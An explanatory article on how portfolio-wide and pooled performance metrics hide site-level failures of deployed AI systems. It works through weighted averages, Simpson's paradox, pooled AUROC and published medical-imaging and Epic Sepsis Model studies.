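# How aggregate deployment metrics conceal site-level AI failures

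## What a portfolio average measures and what it leaves out

An AI system that reads scans, approves loans or forecasts demand usually runs in more than one place. A hospital group installs it in every hospital, and a retailer installs it in every store. Each place is a *site*, with its own patients or customers, equipment and staff. The operator or vendor often reports a single performance figure for all sites, such as 90% accuracy. This *portfolio average* can be correct even when the system performs very badly at one site, mostly because of how averages are calculated.

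A hypothetical system handles 100,000 cases a month and gets 90% of them right at every site. One site handles 1,000 of those cases, or 1%, and its accuracy falls to 50%, perhaps because of a new scanner. The other sites still get 89,100 of their 99,000 cases right and the failing site gets 500 of its 1,000, so the portfolio average falls by only 0.4 points, to 89.6%. Errors at the failing site rise from 100 a month to 500.

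The general formula is a weighted sum. If site *s* has the weight w(s), here its share of all cases, and the result p(s), then

average = w(1) × p(1) + w(2) × p(2) + … + w(k) × p(k),

where the weights add up to 1. When one site of weight *w* loses *d* points and nothing else changes, only its own term changes, and the average falls by *w* × *d*. In the example that is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4.

Suppose the operator investigates whenever the average drops by 2 points. A site with 5% of the cases would have to fall 40 points to trigger an investigation. A site with 1% could fall from 90% accuracy to zero and lower the average by only 0.9 points. Chance can also hide a site's failure. With 10,000 cases a month instead of 100,000, and a steady accuracy of 90%, the average typically shifts by about 0.4 points from one month to the next, as much as a 40-point fall at the 1% site would move it. That site's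 own accuracy, now measured on 100 cases, shifts by about 4 points through chance, so a 40-point fall would be obvious.

The formula also gives the lowest accuracy a single site could have for a given average. If the average is 90%, a site with a tenth of the cases or less could be wrong every time, because perfect results elsewhere would make up for it. A site with a fifth of the cases must be right at least half the time. Most sites in a large portfolio have less than a tenth of the cases, so a 90% average sets no lower limit on their accuracy.

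### The measures that go into the average

The formula can also use measures other than accuracy, the share of cases that the system gets right. For systems that look for a condition and raise alerts, some of these matter more than accuracy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, a tumour counted as flagged if the model's estimate was 10% or more.

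| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the condition, here 434 of 894, or 49%. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags (414 of 434, or 95%), and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that the system leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct (414 of 578, or 72%). Accuracy is 79%. All of these figures except prevalence depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold produces more alerts, which can raise sensitivity but lower specificity. The 10% threshold used here implies that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour they treat.

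*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since the test group had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

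Positive predictive value is worth deriving, because it varies between sites even when the system performs identically at all of them. Among N cases, N × prevalence are true cases, and the system correctly flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining N × (1 − prevalence) are non-cases, and it wrongly flags a share equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing correct alerts by all alerts cancels N:

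positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

With the ADNEX figures, this gives the 72% above. If the same model were used with the same sensitivity and specificity at a clinic where only 5% of tumours are malignant, its positive predictive value would drop to 12%. Roughly seven in eight alerts there would be false, so staff would have a very different opinion of the product from staff at the first site.

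### Three ways of combining sites

"The average over all sites" can mean at least three things. An invented portfolio of three sites shows how far apart they can lie.

| Site | Cases | True cases | True cases flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8,000 | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Centre | 1,500 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| South | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50% |

The *case-weighted average* weights each site by its share of cases: 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 90.5%. The *site-weighted average* counts every site equally and is 75.0%. The *pooled metric* is the sensitivity across all sites' cases combined, which is 770 of 1,000 positive cases, or 77.0%. An operator could truthfully publish any of the three. South has 5% of the cases but accounts for 150 of the 230 missed positives.

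For accuracy, the pooled metric equals the case-weighted average. The two differ here because the metric is sensitivity, whose denominator counts only true cases, and South has 30% of those. Pooled AUROC is even further from an average of site results because it also compares patients at one site with patients at another, which can raise a score or reverse a comparison. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) avoids this by reporting an AUROC for each patient cohort before combining them.

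In machine learning, the pooled metric is called the "micro" version and the equal-weight average the "macro" version; *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (2018) describes the micro version as the one typically found in the literature. Trial statisticians call the corresponding quantities participant-average and cluster-average effects. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) shows when the two differ. For simple means and proportions, they differ only if results depend on site size. The gap between the case-weighted and site-weighted averages equals the covariance between site size and site result, divided by the mean site size, which is 15.5 points in the example. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* mentions that small and large sites may differ in staffing and types of participants, which could make results depend on size.

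The right average depends on the question. The case-weighted average is for judging how many patients the system serves well, and the site-weighted average is for judging how it does at a typical site. The choice can change a conclusion. When Kahan and colleagues re-analysed a published trial, the estimated odds ratio ranged from 1.38, which could easily be chance, to 1.83, which was statistically significant, depending on how they defined the average effect.

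Readers often cannot tell which definition a reported average uses. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) screened 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference and found that 66% described the aggregation method unclearly or not at all. They also aggregated the scores of ten algorithms that outline instruments in surgical video in different ways, such as by frame, video or phase of the operation. The original winner lost first place in 80% of the rankings. The same arithmetic applies when scores are grouped by site instead.

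### Failures that disappear

A good average can conceal five kinds of failure: those at small sites, those offset by gains elsewhere, those in a metric nobody reports, those among uncounted cases, and those in unrecorded contexts within a site.

A failure at a small site barely changes the average because the site has so little weight, as in the opening example, but large sites can fail too. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports results for stomach tissue slides from five hospitals, with each model tested on a hospital that contributed nothing to its training. One standard model had AUROCs of 0.766, 0.845, 0.797, 0.811 and 0.880. The lowest was at a hospital with about 2,600 slides, which was also the hardest for almost every other method. A large failing site lowers the average, but the site-weighted mean of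 0.82 doesn't show which hospital is responsible, or that any single hospital is.

Gains at one site can hide losses at another even when neither site is small. If a site with 10% of the cases loses 9 points and a site with 30% gains 3, the average doesn't change. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in records from 82 hospitals. The study tested ways to attach prediction sets to forecasts of death in intensive care. A prediction set lists the outcomes that remain plausible for a patient, and it should contain the true one 90% of the time. When the hospitals' data were pooled, rates below 90% at some hospitals cancelled rates above 90% at others. When the results were measured hospital by hospital, the new method's advantage over the standard one shrank for all three forecasting models, and cancellation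 explained most of the shrinkage for two of them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with a language-model assistant at Penda Health's clinics made significantly fewer errors in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment. Error rates also varied notably from clinic to clinic, and the overall reduction does not show whether the clinics with the most errors improved as much as the others.

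The chosen metric can also miss a failure. At a site where 2% of cases have the condition, a system that never raises an alert is 98% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial detector of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, in a health system with 17 facilities. The gap between accuracy and sensitivity was smaller there. The detector was 97.8% accurate, but its sensitivity was 86.8%, so it missed about 430 of 3,279 embolisms.

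Calibration is probably the most important omission. According to *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for testing medical AI, the main evidence before deployment is still discrimination over a whole test set, which AUROC measures. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) identifies calibration as the aspect of performance that varies most notably between medical centres. A model that halves every patient's predicted risk at one hospital can keep the same AUROC there while patients who need treatment fall below the treatment threshold.

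Cases that nobody scores, such as scans of too poor a quality to grade, cannot lower any of these figures.

A portfolio average also leaves out contexts within a site that nobody recorded. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem *hidden stratification*. Labels in medical datasets are coarse, so one label covers several visually and clinically distinct groups, and the largest groups dominate any overall measure. Their best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed a model's errors noticed that the cases it missed often had no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain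 and 0.77 without. It did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

The weight-times-drop formula explains how such groups stay hidden. In a hip-fracture dataset from the same paper, sensitivity was 98.1% overall and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total, so their 8-point shortfall lowered overall sensitivity by about half a point. Later work has found similar gaps. In the surgical videos that Reinke and colleagues analysed, the median score for outlining individual instruments, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.34 on frames where instruments crossed. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by how likely a finding was before the X-ray. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUROC was 0.831 in the least likely quarter of patients and 0.738 in the most likely.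 *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that performance also collapses on particular findings in newer models that process images and text together.

A type of case that is too rare to affect the average much at one site can be common at another. The embolism detector that Mansuri and colleagues studied found 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of non-acute ones. Because 88% of the clots were acute, its reported overall sensitivity was 86.8%. At a clinic where half the clots were non-acute, the same two rates would give an overall sensitivity of 77.5%.

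Breaking the average down by site helps, but each site's figure is itself an average over shifts, machines and kinds of patient. A 40-point drop on a scanner that produces 5% of a hospital's images would lower the hospital's figure by only 2 points. Finding that drop requires a record of which scanner took each image. Analysts usually slice results by the attributes in their tables. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical logs do not contain. Automatic searches for groups with many errors help only partly. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method, it largely separated the X-rays with drains from those without, but it failed to find the known weak group in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

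## How combining sites can raise or reverse a score

So far, each site's share of the cases has stayed fixed while its performance changed. Those shares can also change, for instance when a hospital group sends more of its scans to one hospital. The case-weighted average can then move in the opposite direction from the results at every site, as an invented example with two sites shows.

| | Cases, earlier | Accuracy, earlier | Cases, later | Accuracy, later |
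|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 500 | 95% | 900 | 93% |
| Site B | 500 | 70% | 100 | 65% |
| Both | 1,000 | 82.5% | 1,000 | 90.2% |

Accuracy fell by 2 points at site A and by 5 points at site B, yet the portfolio average rose by 7.7 points. The average rose because site A, which was more accurate in both periods, grew from half of the cases to nine tenths. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Edward Simpson described it in a 1951 paper.

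A much smaller shift would also have hidden the losses. If site A's share had grown only to 62.5%, the average would have stayed at 82.5%.

### Separating performance from case mix

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two influences in 1955. Her subject was death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher overall death rate than a younger country even if fewer of its people die at every age. Kitagawa split the difference between two overall rates into a part that comes from the death rates at each age and a part that comes from the age composition. With sites in place of ages, the formula is

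change in average = sum of (mean share × change in result) + sum of (mean result × change in share),

where both sums run over the sites and each mean is the midpoint between the earlier and the later value. In the example:

- performance: 0.70 × (−2) + 0.30 × (−5) = −2.9 points
- case mix: 94 × 0.40 + 67.5 × (−0.40) = +10.6 points

Together they add up exactly to the observed rise of 7.7 points. The midpoints are a compromise between weighting by the earlier shares, which would make the performance part −3.5 points, and weighting by the later shares, which would make it −2.3. Kitagawa's figure is halfway between the two. Economists often use the Oaxaca-Blinder method for similar accounting. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods have the same aim but are equivalent only in special circumstances.

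The decomposition works for any metric that is a proportion, as long as each site is weighted by its share of the metric's denominator. That means its share of true cases for sensitivity and its share of alerts for positive predictive value. The formula can also compare two vendors whose systems run at different mixes of sites. An operator who only wants to avoid the reversal can use the same weights in both periods, because a fixed-weight average must fall if every site's score falls. In the example, the site-weighted average drops from 82.5% to 79.0%.

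However, the performance part does not prove that the system got worse, because the kinds of cases within each site may have changed. Suppose the 400 cases that site B lost were sent to site A. The system originally got 350 of B's 500 cases right. If the 100 that stayed were slightly harder than the rest, and the system got 65 of them right both before and after the move, B's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. The system got 285 of the other 400 right at B. If it gets 362 of them right at A, perhaps because A has a better scanner, its accuracy on those cases is much higher than before but still lower than on A's usual cases, so A's accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. Both sites' figures drop as the table shows, even though no group of patients is worse off.

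In that scenario, the portfolio average is the better measure, since correct results rise from 825 to 902. In another scenario, site B's 400 patients lost access and site A gained 400 new, easier ones, so the same rise reflects no improvement for existing patients. Because both scenarios produce identical tables, an analyst needs a record of where the cases came from and how difficult they were to tell them apart. With that record, the analyst can apply Kitagawa's formula to finer groups than sites.

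### Why a pooled AUROC is not an average

Changes in the sites' shares of cases can make average accuracy across the portfolio misleading, but in any one period that average still lies between the accuracy of the worst site and that of the best. Pooled AUROC, by contrast, can be higher or lower than the AUROC at every site, even within a single dataset.

The reason is that AUROC compares pairs of one true case and one non-case, with ties counting half. When an analyst pools several sites, some pairs come from one site and others match a true case from one site with a non-case from another. Sorting the pairs into these two groups gives

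pooled AUROC = λ × within-site AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-site AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same site. The *within-site AUROC* is the share of same-site pairs that the scores rank correctly, and the *between-site AUROC* is the corresponding share for pairs from different sites. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, states the identity for language models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where each problem plays the part of a site.

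Sudjianto and Liu (2025), who write mainly about credit and fraud models, give a finer version in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. For every combination of sites *i* and *j*, they calculate an AUROC comparing true cases from *i* with non-cases from *j*, and weight it by that combination's share of all pairs of a true case and a non-case. Their small example has six people in two groups. The first group has true cases with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a non-case with 0.4. The second has a true case with 0.6 and non-cases with 0.7 and 0.3. The scores rank eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.89. The one mistake is in the second group, where the AUROC is only 0.5. All five between-group pairs are correct, which raises the pooled AUROC.

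The between-site share grows quickly with the number of sites. If *k* sites are equally large and have the same prevalence, the within-site share λ is 1/*k*. With 20 such hospitals, 95% of the pairs compare patients from different hospitals. Those pairs matter if one team reads all the scans in a single queue and wants the most urgent first. But a doctor at one hospital ranks only that hospital's patients, so for this purpose they are irrelevant.

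The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), doesn't have this problem. Sudjianto and Liu point out that the overall score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by each group's number of cases. It therefore stays between the scores of the best and worst sites, and Kitagawa's formula applies to it.

The two components differ widely in Bulut's own results. Several earlier studies had reported that a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, can predict early in an answer whether the answer will be correct. Bulut rebuilt one of these probes using 128 mathematics problems, each with many attempts. After only four tokens (words or parts of words), the pooled AUROC was 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The probe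 had detected which problems were hard, which is useless for telling a good attempt at a given problem from a bad one. The second figure covers only the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, but these account for 94% of all the failures, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Differences in prevalence

If a model gives every patient at a site the same score, its within-site AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every same-site pair is a tie. Its pooled AUROC can still be high if disease prevalence differs between sites. Suppose patients at the site with more disease get the higher score. Most cases then come from that site and most non-cases from the other, so most between-site pairs are ranked correctly even though the scores don't distinguish between patients at the same site.

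Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, derived a formula for how much this alone can achieve. It gives each person the prevalence at their site as a score:

site-only AUROC = share of pairs whose true case comes from the site with higher prevalence + ½ × share of pairs with equal prevalence,

where pairs from the same site count as having equal prevalence. The calculation needs no model and no patient data beyond the counts.

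Polak and colleagues used five collections of speech recordings in three languages, with 590 speakers in total. Between 11% and 52% of the speakers in each collection had depression. The site-only AUROC was 0.697. Simple classifiers could also identify a speaker's collection from the sound features with at least 97.5% accuracy, so any depression model trained on the same features could have used that information. For all six kinds of features tested, depression models had pooled AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.73 when the training and test data both included speakers from every collection. When the researchers held out a whole collection for testing, the AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

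A drop on a new collection could have other causes, such as a new language. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until every collection had a prevalence of about 19%, which lowered the site-only AUROC to 0.501. With one set of features, the gap between pooled and held-out results shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing about the same number of speakers without changing the prevalences left the gap at 0.209. This is good evidence that prevalence caused much of the gap, but the interval around 0.023 runs from −0.067 to 0.115, so some of the gap may remain. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the site-only AUROC from a model's AUROC, because the site-only AUROC measures how much information site membership provides, not how much of it a particular model uses.

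### Mammograms from two countries

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a model to detect cancer on mammograms from a university hospital in St. Louis and a British research collection. Its AUROC was 0.945 on the combined test set, but 0.838 on the US mammograms alone and 0.892 on the UK ones.

The US part of the test set had 102 cancers and 11,491 non-cancers, a prevalence of 0.9%. The UK part had 590 cancers and 1,290 non-cancers, a prevalence of 31.4%, because the collection contains a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would see. These counts are enough to work out where the 0.945 came from.

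| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | 1,172,082 | 13.3% | 0.838 |
| UK | UK | 761,100 | 8.6% | 0.892 |
| UK | US | 6,779,690 | 76.7% | about 0.97 for both kinds of between-site pair together |
| US | UK | 131,580 | 1.5% | |

About 78% of the pairs compare women from different countries. The pooled AUROC is 0.945, and the same-country pairs contribute 0.133 × 0.838 + 0.086 × 0.892 = 0.188 of it. The different-country pairs contribute the remaining 0.757, so their AUROC is 0.757 / 0.781, or about 0.97. Polak and colleagues' formula gives a site-only AUROC of 0.876 for this test set, so someone who knew only which country each mammogram came from could get a higher pooled score than the model's 0.838 on US women.

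Further tests by Tsue and colleagues indicate that the model did use the country. A second model, trained only to recognise the source of an image, had an AUROC of 0.954. The cancer model gave higher scores to UK mammograms than to US ones, whether or not cancer was present. Its AUROC was 0.367 higher for UK cancers against US non-cancers than for US cancers against UK non-cancers. Only 1.5% of all pairs match a US cancer with a UK non-cancer, so the model's weakness on them hardly affects the pooled AUROC.

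Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model on the same number of cancers from each country, and the same number of non-cancers. Next they removed diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspicion, from the training data.

| Training data | Combined | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Equal sampling from both countries | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
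| Equal sampling, screening mammograms only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

Each change improved the results in both countries but lowered the combined score. A developer who chose by the combined score would have kept the original model, which was the worst of the three in both countries. The US estimates are uncertain because they are based on 102 cancers (the interval for the original model runs from 0.792 to 0.878), so the order of the three models on US women could partly be due to chance.

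The same thing happened within the St. Louis hospital, where the model trained with equal sampling had an AUROC of 0.861 on screening mammograms, 0.862 on diagnostic ones, and 0.903 on the two together. Cancer was about eleven times as common among the diagnostic mammograms.

Tsue and colleagues prefer separate results, although they acknowledge that a model is using a valid signal when it gives higher scores to women who come for a diagnostic mammogram, since these women do have cancer more often. The radiologist already knows why each woman came and needs help identifying which of the women who came for the same reason have cancer. The higher combined figure is even harder to defend where it comes from the difference between the two countries, which arose mostly from the way one collection was put together.

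### When pooling lowers the score

Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is at any site. Tsue and colleagues simulated two datasets with the same AUROC and raised every score in one by a constant. If the dataset with the higher scores also had the higher prevalence, the pooled AUROC was usually too high, and if it had the lower prevalence, the pooled AUROC was too low.

They also derived a formula for the size of the error, assuming normally distributed scores. The following figures come from applying it to two equally large sites, each with an AUROC of 0.80. Scores at site B are one standard deviation higher than at site A for both true cases and non-cases, as might happen if site B had a different scanner.

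| Prevalence at site A | Prevalence at site B | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.86 |
| equal | equal | 0.77 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.68 |

The model ranks patients equally well at both sites in all three rows. A drop from 0.80 to 0.68 could lead a buyer to reject a useful product, but it would also indicate a real problem. If scores differ that much between the sites, a single threshold cannot suit both, and calibration must be poor at one or both.

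Tsue and colleagues mainly recommend reporting each dataset separately. As a second option, they suggest giving all sites in the test set the same prevalence. This removes the inflation, but the pooled AUROC is then too low if scores differ much between sites, as the middle row shows. They consider it accurate only when that difference is small, below about 0.4 standard deviations in their simulation. For the large trials on which regulators base their decisions, they suggest balancing prevalence across sites if the trial must rely on a pooled AUROC.

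When readers want a single figure, analysts can compute the AUROC within each site and then combine the results. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends this for studies at several medical centres and calls one such summary the centre-adjusted AUC. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*, which reports an AUROC for each patient cohort, includes a cohort in its combined figure only if it has at least thirty pairs of one true case and one non-case. This threshold is low enough that a cohort with three true cases and ten non-cases would meet it. A figure combined this way avoids the errors from between-site pairs, but it is still an average and can hide a weak site.

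The same problem occurs outside medicine. *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* (Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues, 2025) discusses maps that predict where a species lives or where gold deposits lie. The AUROC of such a map can differ markedly between a region and a part of it, and Simpson's paradox can result.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Researchers have known about this effect in medical AI for years. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on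 new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which contributed no training data.

Ranking the X-rays only by the hospital they came from gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set. The models could easily have done something similar, since a network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it in more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue to the hospital was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Covering the marker would not have done much to hide the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images nearly three quarters of image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

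For anyone who has to use the alerts, specificity shows the effect better than AUROC does. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that the model would find 95% of the pneumonias. Specificity was then 71% on the combined set, 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at the NIH. A hospital that relied on the combined figure would have expected false alarms for about 29% of patients without pneumonia, but the rate would have been 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at the NIH.

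These comparisons don't show whether prevalence was the cause, because the hospitals differed in many other ways. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines on inpatient wards, and the software that processed its radiology reports counted a case as pneumonia more readily. Zech and colleagues therefore drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a model on each group and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays. The site-only AUROC in the table comes from Polak and colleagues' formula.

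| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | Site-only AUROC | Model, both hospitals pooled | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled AUROC rose as the difference in prevalence between the hospitals grew, in either direction. The Indiana AUROC did not rise. It was nearly the same as the pooled AUROC when prevalence was equal and lower in the other rows, possibly because the models learned less about pneumonia when they could more easily use the hospital to predict it. The Indiana decline is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and its interval for the balanced model runs from 0.645 to 0.819. The rise in the pooled AUROC is far larger than chance would explain.

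### Reversed rankings among models

A developer choosing among candidate models usually picks the one with the best average. The mammography results show how this can go wrong when the average includes between-site pairs, but it can also go wrong with plain accuracy at a single new hospital. Machine-learning researchers have often found that models which are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on data from elsewhere, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If the pattern holds, the best model at one hospital is a safe choice for another. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it holds throughout the new data or only on average.

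The chest X-ray experiment used 1,800 models trained to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The models were trained on images from four public collections and tested on 71,433 new images from an institution that had contributed no training data. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86.

Salaudeen and colleagues then searched for new images where the relation was reversed, using a method called OODSelect (OOD stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data). They first recorded which models classified which new images correctly. They then gave every image a weight between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusted the weights step by step to minimise the correlation between the models' accuracy on the selected images and their accuracy on familiar data. A penalty kept the number of selected images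 close to a target. The search used 60% of the models, and another 20% were used to choose its settings. The reported correlations come from the last 20%, which they had kept out of the selection.

The method found a subset of 55,000 new images, 77% of the total, on which models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse. The correlation was about −0.60, though a more detailed table in the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of this size. The correlation was −0.95 or lower for subsets of 2,500 to 40,000 images and disappeared at 60,000.

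A model's accuracy on all the new images is 0.77 times its accuracy on the subset plus 0.23 times its accuracy on the rest. The correlation can therefore be negative in the subset but strongly positive overall if accuracy on the other 16,433 images rises steeply enough with accuracy on familiar data. Their upward slope must be more than three times as steep as the subset's downward slope to cancel it.

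Two controls tested simpler explanations for the reversal. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, 0.84 at 55,000 images, so smaller numbers alone don't produce the reversal. The other control used the images that the most models got wrong, in case the method had just found blurred or mislabelled X-rays. The correlation was zero for up to 1,000 of these images and mildly negative for somewhat larger sets, with a low of −0.44. At 55,000 images it was 0.84, the same as for random images, so difficult images alone cannot explain the reversal in the large subset either.

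Salaudeen and colleagues found these subsets by searching for them, and a search through 71,433 images might find a group with almost any property. They argue that a subset with a negative correlation need not exist, because it requires images on which the better models systematically do worse, and some datasets contain few of these. In a collection of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. The reversal also held for models that the search had not used, though it was weaker when those models had entirely different architectures. The chest X-ray subset also had some medical coherence, with 68% of its images in a category of pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% overall.

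Testing on unused models answers part of the objection by showing that the pattern belongs to those images and is not an accident of the models used to select them. There was no corresponding test on unused images, so it is unknown whether a hospital could tell in advance which of its next patients belong to the affected group. A difference of 68% against 61% would not help much in identifying them. The reversal may also depend on the kind of model. Vision-language models, which process images and text together and had no specific training for this task, showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because these models may have been trained on all of the images or none of them.

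The publicized version of the result is stronger than the data support. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT article, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. Those percentages match the largest subsets in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 across hundreds of models is a modest tendency, so the best model on average need not come last in those subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues write more cautiously in the conference proceedings abstract that accuracy on the line can be an artefact of combining dissimilar examples, and their evidence for the chest X-rays supports that.

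## Why the same system performs differently from hospital to hospital

Few AI products have as many published results from individual hospitals as the Epic Sepsis Model, so it gives a good idea of how much sites can differ and why. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, builds the model into its software. About every 15 minutes, the model turns the data in each patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Staff see an alert when the score reaches the threshold their hospital has chosen.

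### Version 1 in nine hospitals

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

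One hospital could be an exception, so a second study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. University of Michigan IHPI summarises the study in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) got each hospital's AUROC from the researchers and included it in a later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

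| Hospital | Encounters | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

At hospital A, the model ranked patients barely better than chance. Hospital A was also the largest, with 29% of the encounters, so the case-weighted average (0.63) is lower than the site-weighted average (0.65).

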